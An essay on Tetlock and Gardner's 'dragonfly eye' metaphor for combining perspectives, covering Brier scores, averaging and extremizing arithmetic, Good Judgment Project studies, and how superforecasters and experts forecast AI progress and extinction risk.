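# Tetlock's dragonfly eye and the combining of perspectives in forecasting

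## What the dragonfly eye means and why combining views can help

The dragonfly eye is a metaphor for looking at a question from many sides and merging the views into a single forecast. It comes from *Superforecasting* (2015), a popular book by University of Pennsylvania psychologist Philip Tetlock and journalist Dan Gardner about people who predict political and economic events unusually well. Most of the forecasters they describe were volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a team that Tetlock co-led in a US government forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. About 2% of the volunteers were accurate enough for Tetlock to call them superforecasters.

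The dragonfly eye first appears in chapter 3 of *Superforecasting*, in a passage on "foxes", Tetlock's name for experts who draw on many ideas, unlike "hedgehogs", who rely on one big one. Up to thirty thousand tiny lenses cover each of a dragonfly's eyes, according to the excerpt in Principus' *Philip Tetlock, Dan Gardner* (2022). Each lens has a slightly different position and therefore a different perspective, and the brain merges these into vision sharp enough to catch insects in flight. Foxes do something similar with ideas and sources. Tetlock and Gardner call this aggregation, which means combining several forecasts or lines of reasoning into one, by a formula or by judgment. A crowd can do this, but a fox does it "within one skull", a phrase from the book quoted in Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*.

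The dragonfly returns several times, and not always with the same meaning. In chapter 6 it stands for a leader who averages the probabilities that several advisers give, perhaps with more weight on the advisers the leader trusts. In chapter 7 it ends a list of steps that sums up the method of chapter 5: split the question into parts, take an outside view, take an inside view, compare notes with other people and with prediction markets, then synthesize. The portrait of the typical superforecaster in chapter 8 includes the trait "dragonfly-eyed", meaning that the person values diverse views and works them into his or her own. (How firmly the portrait rests on evidence is unclear. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, found it hard to tell how much of the advice came from data and how much from Tetlock's interviews.)

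Tetlock and Gardner describe the dragonfly eye most explicitly in their appendix, *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters* (2015). Under the fifth commandment, they urge forecasters to look for the clashing causal forces in each problem. Classical dialectics sets a thesis against an antithesis, but a forecaster using dragonfly eye has to combine many views into a single picture. They call this synthesis an art and write, "There are no paint-by-number rules here." Yet chapter 6 describes averaging, which is about as close to a paint-by-number rule as forecasting gets. The dragonfly eye therefore refers to both a formula and a skill that supposedly has no formula, and the reasons for expecting each to work are different.

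### Scoring a forecast

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen, such as a 60% chance of rain tomorrow. A single forecast like that can't be marked right or wrong, but a long run of them can be scored. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The 60% forecast scores 0.16 if it rains (0.4 squared) and 0.36 if it stays dry (0.6 squared).

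Those figures and the worked examples below use a scale from 0 to 1. The meteorologist Glenn Brier's original 1950 version doubles the scores for yes/no questions, so they range from 0 to 2, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.5 instead of 0.25. Tetlock and Gardner use the doubled scale.

Two different skills go into a good score. Calibration is the match between probabilities and frequencies: of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% happen. That alone doesn't take anyone very far. Someone who always says 80% and is right 80% of the time has perfect calibration, and so has someone who always says 93% and is right 93% of the time, but on the 0-to-2 scale Kokotajlo works out their scores as 0.32 and about 0.13. The difference between them is discrimination, the ability to give high probabilities to what happens and low ones to what does not. (*Superforecasting*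 has "resolution" for the same thing.)

An outside view is an estimate based on how often similar events have happened, while an inside view starts from the particulars of the case. Tetlock and Gardner recommend starting with the outside view because people tend to adjust too little from their starting number. *Inside a Superforecaster's Toolbox*, a short guide from Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, follows the same order and then adds other perspectives.

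### The Arafat question and a number game

The book's main worked example concerns Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, who died in a French military hospital in November 2004 after a sudden illness. Years later, a team in Lausanne tested his belongings for polonium-210, a radioactive poison. According to Scientific American's *No Firm Proof That Arafat Was Poisoned*, urine-stained underwear showed almost 100 times the normal background level. France opened a murder investigation, and investigators exhumed his body on 27 November 2012. The tournament question, shown in Gardner's lecture slides, *Superforecasting* (2016), was whether either the French or the Swiss inquiry would find "elevated levels of polonium in the remains of Yasser Arafat's body".

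Very few people know anything about polonium in graves, so the first step is to break the question into parts. Could a laboratory still detect the poison after eight years? A writer in the London Review of Books doubted it in the week of the exhumation. Half of any amount of polonium-210 decays every 138 days, and eight years is about 21 of these periods, which leaves less than a millionth of the original dose. But the polonium on the underwear would have been decaying for just as long, and the Lausanne team had found it. If detection was possible, how could polonium have got there? Gardner lists three ways: Israel poisoned Arafat, a Palestinian rival poisoned him, or somebody planted it.

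An outside view would ideally start with how often tests on exhumed bodies find the suspected poison. That figure wasn't available, so chapter 5 uses a rough range instead. Officials do not dig up a national leader without any evidence, so the chance should be above 20%, but a positive result is far from certain, so it should be below 80%. The midpoint, 50%, becomes the starting estimate. This is a weak basis for a base rate, but it keeps the forecaster from starting at an extreme such as 3% or 97%.

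The inside view can be illustrated with invented numbers. A forecaster who has read about the underwear might give 30% to poisoning by Israel, 15% to poisoning by a rival and 10% to someone planting the polonium. That makes a 55% chance that somebody put polonium in the body or the grave. If a laboratory would detect it 80% of the time, the chance of a "yes" by this route is 44%. In the remaining 56% of cases, one of the two teams might still report a raised level because of contamination or a natural source. If the chance of that is 20%, it adds about 11 percentage points. The inside view then comes to about 55%, close to the outside view.

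The forecaster then looks for people who disagree. Someone leaning towards yes should hear the best case for no (decay, poor samples, cautious laboratories), and someone leaning towards no should notice that a positive result from either team is enough. Suppose our forecaster ends at 60%. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, said that the best superforecasters listed the various routes, which put them "on the higher side of 'maybe'".

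Other people read the question as "did Israel kill Arafat?" Psychologists call this attribute substitution, which means answering an easier question in place of a hard one. Tetlock recalled that some forecasters took the question as an attack on Israel, answered no, and regarded anyone who disagreed as an anti-Semite, which ended the group's discussion fairly quickly. On the invented numbers above, a calm answer to the substitute question would be 30%, and an indignant one might be 5%. Even the calm answer is about half the right figure, because it leaves out every way the answer could be yes without Israel's involvement.

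In November 2013 the Swiss team reported polonium at levels the scientists thought could not have occurred naturally, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Arafat's death becomes a whodunit* (2013). The answer to the forecasting question was therefore yes. A forecast of 60% gets a Brier score of 0.16, a forecast of 30% gets 0.49, and a forecast of 5% gets 0.90. Chemistry World's *French team claims radiation traces in the former Palestinian leader's body* reports that the French investigators disagreed with the Swiss and concluded that the polonium came ultimately from radon gas. Their dispute matters a great deal to whether Arafat was murdered, but it doesn't change the answer to the forecasting question.

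One case shows very little about whether a method works. Someone convinced of Israel's guilt could have made the same substitution, answered 95%, and scored better than all the careful forecasters.

Chapter 3 leads up to the dragonfly with a different kind of failure, in which correct reasoning produces a losing answer. In 1997 the economist Richard Thaler ran a contest in the *Financial Times* that asked readers to pick a whole number from 0 to 100. The guess closest to two-thirds of the average guess would win. If everyone picks at random, the average is 50, so the best guess is 33. If everyone guesses 33, the best guess is 22. If everyone guesses 22, it is 15, and so on. Players who are perfectly rational, and who all know that the others are too, end at zero. The average guess was 18.91 and the winning number was 13, according to Thaler (2000), *From Homo Economicus to Homo Sapiens*,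 and Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues (1999), *One, Two, (Three), Infinity*, which uses Thaler's data. Thaler got nearly the same result when he repeated the contest in 2015, with an average of 17.3 and a winning guess of 12, according to Chicago Booth's *Keynes's 'Beauty Contest'*.

A player who sees the argument for guessing zero also needs to consider that many readers will not reason that far. Simply averaging the answers 33, 22 and 0 gives about 18, which is very near the field's average guess and therefore too high to win. A player who understands how these answers fit together treats them as a sample of the other contestants' guesses and takes two-thirds of their average, which gives about 12. This lands so close to 13 partly by luck, since the choice of three answers was arbitrary.

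### The arithmetic of averaging

All the same, plain averaging has something solid behind it. Call the true value $T$, the estimates $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and their average $m$. Then

$$(m-T)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-T)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-m)^2 .$$

The squared error of the average equals the average squared error minus the spread of the estimates. This follows from writing each error $x_i-T$ as $(x_i-m)+(m-T)$, squaring it, and averaging over all the estimates. The cross term vanishes because the deviations from $m$ add up to zero.

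If an event happens, so $T=1$, and three forecasts gave it probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117. The forecasts' average squared distance from their mean of 0.7 is 0.027. Subtracting this from 0.117 gives 0.09, the squared error of the average forecast, which matches the direct calculation (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09.

Because the spread can't be negative, the squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the mean of the members' squared errors. This holds however inaccurate the members are and however much they copy one another. The best member can still beat the average, as the forecaster who said 0.9 did here with a score of 0.01, but one seldom knows beforehand who the best member will be.

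A new estimate changes both terms in the formula, so more disagreement does not necessarily make the average more accurate. If a fourth forecaster says 0.1, the spread more than triples, to 0.0875, but the average squared error rises to 0.29. The squared error of the new average (0.55) is 0.2025, more than twice that of the average of the first three forecasts.

Even a bad estimate can improve an average if it errs in the opposite direction, because the errors partly cancel. Suppose three people have guessed the weight of a crate and their average is 30 kg too low. A fourth guess improves the average if it is less than 30 kg too low, or if it is too high by less than 210 kg. Errors cannot cancel this way in forecasts of a single yes/no event. The outcome is 0 or 1, so every forecast short of certainty errs in the same direction, and a new one helps on that question only if it is closer to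 the outcome than the current average. The benefit has to come over many questions, with different forecasters closer to the outcome on different questions.

How large a benefit to expect depends on how far people make the same mistakes. Suppose that each estimate has an error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two estimates have correlation $r$. Adding up the $n$ variances and the $n(n-1)$ covariances and dividing by $n^2$ gives

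$$\mathrm{Var}(m)=\sigma^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{n}\right).$$

The second part shrinks as $n$ grows, but the first part stays the same. The table gives the variance of the average as a share of the variance of one estimate.

| Number of estimates | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
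| 100 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.80 |

When forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of a hundred forecasts is barely more accurate than the average of ten, and the average of any number is no more accurate than that of two forecasts with independent errors. A bias that everyone shares is worse, because averaging doesn't reduce it at all. If all the forecasters lean ten points too high, so does their average, however many there are. In a passage that Principus excerpts, Tetlock and Gardner write that combining uniform perspectives "only produces more of the same".

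This should be a bigger problem for one forecaster combining several views than for a crowd. One person's views all draw on the same memory, temperament and reading, so their errors are presumably well correlated. Doug Lorch, one of the best superforecasters, tried to diversify his reading. According to Life Itself's account of the book, he built a database of hundreds of sources, tagged them by ideology, subject and place of origin, and wrote a program that picked what to read next with an emphasis on variety.

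### Averaging, pooling and reconciling

Each unit of a dragonfly's compound eye points in its own direction and takes in light from a small patch of the scene. The brain assembles these patches into a picture rather than averaging them. If it averaged all thirty thousand readings, the insect would see one uniform shade of grey. Tetlock and Gardner write of unique perspectives, which suggests many observers watching the same thing, but each unit of the eye views a different part of the scene.

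Combining different pieces of evidence, or pooling, can give a very different answer from averaging forecasts. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%. Each then learns one fact that is three times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't, so each moves to odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. The average of their forecasts is 75%. But if the two facts are separate pieces of evidence, someone who knew both would multiply the odds, 3 × 3, and get 9 to 1, or 90%. If both forecasters had read the same newspaper story, 75% would be right. Both forecasts are 75% in either case, so you can't tell from the forecasts alone how to combine them. This is the reasoning behind extremizing, which moves a combined probability away from 50%. Tetlock explained that extremizing is more justified when a forecast has more diverse inputs, and less justified when the forecasters already know one another's arguments.

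Rival explanations are harder to combine because they disagree about how the world works. In the appendix, Tetlock and Gardner describe a dove, who believes that threatening military action never brings peace, and a hawk, who believes that appeasement never works. Suppose the dove gives a 10% chance that a threat will get a government to negotiate, and the hawk gives 80%. Their average is 45%, which follows from neither theory, though the formula still guarantees that it does no worse than the two forecasts do on average. In their fifth commandment, Tetlock and Gardner instead recommend being a "dove-hawk" with a view of when toughness works and when softness does, who might say 15% about this government and 75% about the next one. If that view is right, it improves discrimination, which always averaging the two forecasts would not. Each side should list in advance the signs that would move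 it towards the other.

Kokotajlo reads the fifth commandment as a kind of mental wisdom of the crowds, in which a forecaster collects many causal models and aggregates their judgments. On that reading, it would again amount to averaging, or something close to it, and would at least give the forecaster a procedure. Tetlock and Gardner's own wording leaves much more to judgment. One reader of an online transcript of the *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters* called them "exceedingly useless" because most of them recommend the right balance between two extremes with too little context to find it. That is harsh, but it partly applies to the fifth. Two conscientious forecasters could follow it exactly, arrive at 25% and 65%, and be unable to use it to tell which of them had gone wrong.

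## What studies of human forecasters show

### Foxes, hedgehogs and simple rules

Tetlock's preference for foxes goes back to *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), his book about a study that ran for almost two decades. He asked 284 experts to forecast political and economic events inside and outside their own fields, mostly one, three or five years ahead. According to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a question usually had three possible outcomes, such as GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and the expert divided ten points among them.

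Some accounts of the study put the number of forecasts at about 28,000, while Quillette's *Inside the Superforecasters Q and A with Michael Story* (2015) puts it at 82,000. Both totals probably count the same answers, since a question with three outcomes needs three probabilities, and 82,000 divided by three is a little over 27,000.

The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience, yet they barely beat a rule that gives every outcome one chance in three. They weren't noticeably better in their own fields than outside them. This result made the book famous, but in *Long range subjective probability* Tetlock and co-authors complain that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did. For example, the experts clearly beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. Collins reports that the economist Bryan Caplan also objected that the questions were hard and the answer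 options narrow, which made the equal-chances rule look better.

Thinking style made more difference than expertise. Tetlock used a questionnaire to place each expert on a scale from hedgehog to fox, and foxes had better calibration and better discrimination. They also changed their minds more when events surprised them. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can be used to calculate how far a forecaster should move. Foxes moved about 59% of that distance and hedgehogs about 19%. If the correct change was a drop from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would go to about 62% and a typical hedgehog to about 74%. But experts of both kinds nearly always worked out the odds as if their own interpretation of the situation were correct, so even the foxes fell well short of the dragonfly ideal.

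Averaging removed most of the foxes' advantage. The average of the foxes' forecasts beat about 70% of individual foxes, while the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, and the two averages were about equally accurate. Hedgehogs have different big ideas, so their extreme errors partly cancel. A fox is therefore a much better single adviser than a hedgehog, but averaging the forecasts of a group of hedgehogs may work as well as averaging those of a group of foxes.

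Two other results from the book count against simply concluding that open-minded people forecast best. Rules that just extended the recent past into the future were more accurate than both foxes and hedgehogs, and more elaborate statistical models beat them by a wide margin. One good outside view predicted better than experts who also weighed other considerations.

The other result came from a scenario exercise in which Tetlock asked some experts whether Canada would break up. He then split the possible futures into many branches with different election results, referendums and economic conditions. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the average total was 1.58, and 2.09 for foxes, presumably because they found it easier to imagine how each branch could happen. Scaling the numbers back to 1 didn't undo the distortion. If a fox starts at 20% for a breakup, and the branches later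 add up to 90% for and 119% against, scaling gives 43% for a breakup, more than twice the original forecast. After this exercise the foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

### The Good Judgment Project

*Expert Political Judgment* compared people who already thought in different ways. The Good Judgment Project had thousands of volunteers, so it could run experiments by assigning them to different conditions. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency for the US intelligence services, sponsored the project. In 2011 IARPA had five university-based groups compete on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would stop being Italy's prime minister before 2012.

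The benchmark was the plain average of a control group's forecasts. According to Tetlock, IARPA thought it ambitious to ask for a 20% improvement on this in the first year and 50% in the fourth. Kokotajlo collects the margins that *Superforecasting* reports: the project beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and beat rival university teams by 30% to 70%. (These percentages seem to be reductions in Brier score.)

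Such margins reflect the combined effects of recruitment, training, teamwork and the aggregation algorithm. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, separated some of these effects by randomly assigning people to work alone or in online teams, with or without training. After the first year, they also put the 60 best forecasters into five elite teams. The table gives average second-year Brier scores, on the 0-to-2 scale, for questions that stayed open at least a month.

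| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Individuals, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The training took less than an hour and covered base rates, averaging and common biases. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that it improved individuals' scores by 6% to 12% in each of the four years, which is a lot for so short a course. In the first year, some volunteers instead took a course that taught them to imagine more futures. It worked about as well as the main course in the 2016 paper's analysis and somewhat less well in the 2014 paper's. That course looks like the exercise that confused the foxes, but it also taught people to make their probabilities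 add up to 1, and imagining more scenarios may be safe enough with that check.

Teamwork helped more than training. In the first year, some people worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts. In the last week of a question, untrained people scored 0.31 alone, 0.30 if they could see others' forecasts, and 0.22 in teams. Across the whole year, seeing others' forecasts gave a clear advantage over working alone, but a smaller one than teamwork did. Because people were randomly assigned to these conditions, this is good evidence that contact with other people makes forecasters more accurate. It's harder to say that sharing perspectives caused the improvement, because team members also shared news, motivated one another and had extra lessons in how to work together.

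The superforecasters' first-week forecasts were about as good as the last-week forecasts of untrained individuals. Much of their lead came from discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Selection mattered, since people who did well in one year tended to do well in the next. But superforecasters also worked with other superforecasters and put in far more effort, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 in ordinary teams. The 2014 paper had no comparison in which superforecasters worked alone, so its results don't show how much of the lead was due to talent.

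Forecasters who use better methods still do worse on some questions. One question in 2011 was whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill somebody by the end of the year. The best forecasters began near the base rate of 20% and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks went by. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone.

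### Extremizing

The project's official forecasts came from an algorithm. It gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, combined them, and then extremized the result. A common formula for the last step is

$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{p^a}{p^a+(1-p)^a},$$

where $p$ is the combined probability and $a$ sets the strength of the push. With $a=1$ nothing changes. With $a=2$, a forecast of 70% becomes 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84.5%, and a forecast of 30% becomes 15.5%. A forecast of 50% stays where it is.

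The formula amounts to raising the odds to the power $a$. For the two forecasters at 75% in the earlier example, $a=2$ is right if their evidence is entirely separate, and $a=1$ if it is the same. Forecasters in a real crowd share some of their evidence but not all of it, so the project estimated $a$ from earlier data.

Moving a forecast from 70% to 84.5% improves its Brier score by 0.066 on the 0-to-1 scale if the event happens, but worsens it by 0.224 if it doesn't. The change improves the average score only if events that the crowd puts at 70% happen more than about 77% of the time. An unnamed expert whom Kokotajlo interviewed thought later data showed that the algorithm's success in the tournament was a fluke. That is one person's opinion, but the arithmetic shows how a few surprises could reverse the result.

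Tetlock said that extremizing often made ordinary crowds almost as accurate as superforecasters but improved the superforecasters' own forecasts little. The usual explanation is that superforecasters already know one another's arguments. At the 2015 Edge class, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman challenged this explanation by asking why not keep the superforecasters apart and extremize their average, if conversation was what made extremizing useless.

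Tetlock replied that the project had several superforecaster teams, which communicated very little with one another, and that extremizing across the teams still gave little benefit. Barbara Mellers, who led the project with Tetlock, added that superforecasters knew much more in total than ordinary forecasters and shared what they knew. Kahneman responded, "That's odd." Mellers's point explains why a single team's forecast needs little extremizing, but the result across teams is still a bit odd, since separate teams should hold some separate evidence. Perhaps they all read the same news. Kahneman wanted to know about superforecasters working alone, and neither reply gave results for them.

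### Does looking from many sides cause accuracy?

Superforecasters may value many perspectives and also be clever, well informed and hard-working. To find out which traits went with accuracy, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 volunteers over two years. One questionnaire measured actively open-minded thinking, the tendency to weigh evidence without favouring one's existing beliefs. It had a correlation of −0.10 with Brier scores. Lower scores are better, so more open-minded volunteers tended to be slightly more accurate, but the correlation accounts for about 1% of the variation in scores between forecasters. Volunteers also rated themselves as foxes or hedgehogs. The more hedgehog-like did slightly worse, with a correlation of 0.09, which the paper does not count as significant.

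Other factors correlated much more strongly with accuracy. The correlation with Brier scores was −0.23 for performance on a test of pattern recognition, −0.30 for belonging to a team and −0.49 for the number of forecasts per question. The last figure partly reflects timing, because people who keep updating their forecasts can use later news. The effect disappeared when the analysis included only first forecasts.

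The questionnaire probably understates the value of open-mindedness. These volunteers had agreed to let strangers score their opinions for months, and they averaged 5.9 out of 7 on the questionnaire, which left little variation to study. It also measured whether they agreed that people should consider opposing arguments, not whether they did so themselves.

Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, measured the combining of perspectives more directly by analysing the reasons people wrote for their forecasts. A program scored each text for dialectical complexity, which means weighing competing considerations against each other. The paper contrasts the "howevers" of this kind of writing with the "moreovers" of someone piling up reasons on one side. A second program looked for comparison classes, the groups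 of similar past events that an outside view needs. For example, when asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019, one forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, while another used a comparison class by noting that the last such launch was in 2017.

Dialectical complexity and the use of comparison classes both correlated with accuracy. Among 485 paid online workers in a 2019 tournament, the correlations were 0.20 for dialectical complexity and 0.18 for comparison classes. In data from the Good Judgment Project, they were 0.28 and 0.32. (Karvetski and colleagues reversed the scale, so a positive correlation means greater accuracy.) Longer texts scored higher on both features, but each feature predicted accuracy better than length did. Weighing both sides also predicted accuracy better than giving many reasons on one side. These are the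 best figures in favour of the dragonfly habit, but the correlations are modest and don't establish that the habit improves accuracy. Forecasters who know more about a subject will probably also think of more counterarguments, so knowledge may explain part of the correlation.

In an experiment in its fourth year, the project told some forecasters that it would judge them on how well their written reasons followed the training guidelines, which included a heading for other perspectives. This added about 21 words to each explanation but improved accuracy by only 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 for training and 0.18 for working in a team.

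The most awkward result for the dragonfly eye comes from the same guidelines. Chang and colleagues asked trained forecasters to mark which of the ten principles they had used in each explanation. Only comparison classes were associated with significantly better accuracy. Use of "other perspectives" was associated with significantly *worse* accuracy, with an average score of 0.63 (lower is better), compared with 0.17 for comparison classes and 0.49 for people with no training.

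This doesn't prove that looking for other perspectives harms accuracy. People may tick that box when they are confused. The only other box that went with worse accuracy was the one for post-mortems, which people tick after they have already made a bad forecast. The principle also covered political viewpoints and blind spots such as revolutions, which is narrower than the fifth commandment. Ticked boxes are also poor evidence of what people did. For comparison classes, where Karvetski and colleagues could check the boxes against the text, the two measures correlated at only 0.29, and the text predicted accuracy about twice as well. Still, a forecaster's claim to have considered other perspectives is no reason to trust the forecast more.

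### A second guess from the same person

A forecaster working alone can also make several estimates and average them, which psychologists call the inner crowd. *The Psychology of Second Guesses* credits Vul and Pashler (2008) and Herzog and Hertwig (2009), among others, with showing that this gives a benefit similar to that of a real crowd, but smaller.

The largest test used a casino promotion. In three successive years, the Dutch chain Holland Casino invited visitors to guess how many objects were in a giant plastic champagne glass, for a prize of €100,000. Many people guessed more than once. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) analysed almost 1.2 million guesses. It measured errors on a logarithmic scale because a few people guessed absurdly high. In 2013 the mean squared error was 3.12 for people's first guesses, 2.73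 for their second guesses and 2.47 for the average of the two.

So a second guess does help, but another person helps much more. Averaging five guesses from one person was as good as averaging single guesses from about 1.4 to 1.7 people, and ten guesses were still worth fewer than two people. To see why, split the error of a guess into a bias that everyone shares, a personal bias with variance $\tau^2$, and random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Averaging endless guesses from one person removes the noise but leaves $\tau^2$. Averaging one guess from each of $T$ people reduces both, to $(\tau^2+\sigma^2)/T$. The two methods are equally good when

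$$T=1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}.$$

After removing the effects of learning, van Dolder and van den Assem found that personal bias had about twice the variance of noise, so $T$ is about 1.5. On this task, averaging any number of guesses from one person would therefore be less accurate than averaging one guess each from two strangers.

Averaging two guesses cut the squared error by 16% to 18% if people made both at once, and by about 30% if they made them more than five weeks apart, when the first guess had less influence on the second. Earlier studies that van Dolder and van den Assem review also found larger gains when people had to base the second estimate on different knowledge or assumptions. That instruction is much closer to the dragonfly eye than guessing again how many casino chips are in a glass, and a political question gives a forecaster far more to reconsider. The casino figures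 may therefore understate what one careful person can do, but they are still a reason to ask a colleague first.

A huge crowd can also be badly wrong. In 2015, the geometric mean of more than 400,000 entries was 86% too high, even though a geometric mean limits the influence of very high guesses. It beat only about half of the individual guesses.

### The comparison with intelligence analysts

The best-known claim about the Good Judgment Project is that its amateurs beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified information, but the evidence is weaker than the claim's fame suggests. The *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported it from classified sources. Tetlock, who said he could discuss it only because Ignatius had published it, put the margin at 25% or 30%. Kokotajlo's figure comes from Tetlock's remarks, so it isn't independent confirmation.

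Even if the figure is right, the comparison was between two systems, the Good Judgment Project and a prediction market inside the intelligence community where analysts traded on the outcomes of events. A later review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, first used "superforecasters" to describe the project's results, then changed this to "the Good Judgment Project's best-performing aggregation method" as the more prudent wording. The project's advantage may have come largely from its algorithm, or from weaknesses in the analysts' market. Tetlock expected economists to object that a market without real money isn't a proper test, and he acknowledged that the tournament had not shown superforecasters reliably beating large financial markets.

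## Panels that forecast AI progress

Elections and missile tests have happened many times, so a forecaster can start from how often each outcome occurred. Advanced AI has few comparable cases, and many of the outcomes people worry about are decades away. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments fit such questions badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find short-run events that stand in for the long run. Tetlock and his colleagues still ran a tournament on such questions.

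### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and its 59 questions covered AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other threats, some as far ahead as 2100. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined online groups made up of only superforecasters or only experts, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). In later stages, superforecasters and experts came together to argue. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

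Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, so the tournament's organisers paid participants for persuasive arguments and for accurate predictions of what other participants would say. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the people who were best at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. They may have been better forecasters overall, or they may only have been better at judging what the other participants believed. The method can't expose an error that all the participants share, because someone who makes the same error will predict the others' answers very well.

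Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI, where the experts' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Neither group materially moved the other in four months of debate, despite payments for persuasion. The researchers think participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since no result would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

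The groups may also have failed to converge for more ordinary reasons. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement recalled waiting more than a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous users. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual sample, since 42% of them had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement much concerned with AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. So the tournament is only weak evidence that debate can't bring such groups closer to agreement.

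If two groups won't agree, one can still average their forecasts, but the result depends on the formula. The ordinary average of 3% and 0.38% is about 1.7%, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1.1%. There are no past extinctions we could use to judge which is better. The wording of a question can matter far more than the formula. When the organisers asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude. A larger sample would make the average for each wording steadier but wouldn't bring the two averages closer together.

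### How the first forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers (the total is higher than 59 because many questions had several dates). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate, and that the best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

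The median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants. Individuals failed to beat two crude rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast did perhaps slightly better than the no-change rule but did not beat the trend rule. The questions favored these rules, since many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

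On the AI questions, however, nearly everyone underestimated how fast AI would progress. Forecasting closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The table gives the probability each group assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
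| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Averaging the Olympiad forecasts helped little because both groups missed in the same direction. On the 0-to-1 scale, the forecasts of 2.3% and 8.6% get Brier scores of 0.955 and 0.835, which average 0.895. The average forecast, 5.45%, scores 0.894. This improvement of 0.001 equals the spread term in the formula for squared errors. Extremizing would have made the forecast worse, since squaring the odds ($a=2$) turns 5.45% into 0.3%.

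Before July 2025, the agreement between the two groups would have looked reassuring, because they had different training and disagreed strongly about extinction, yet both thought a gold medal very unlikely. One surprise doesn't prove that 2.3% was a bad forecast, since events with that probability do happen. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence of bad forecasting, but weaker than four independent mistakes would be, because all four depended on the same rapid improvement in AI.

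A general rule about technology couldn't have fixed the problem either. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Any weighted average of the two forecasts would have been too low. Expecting slower progress would have improved the hydrogen forecasts but made the AI forecasts worse.

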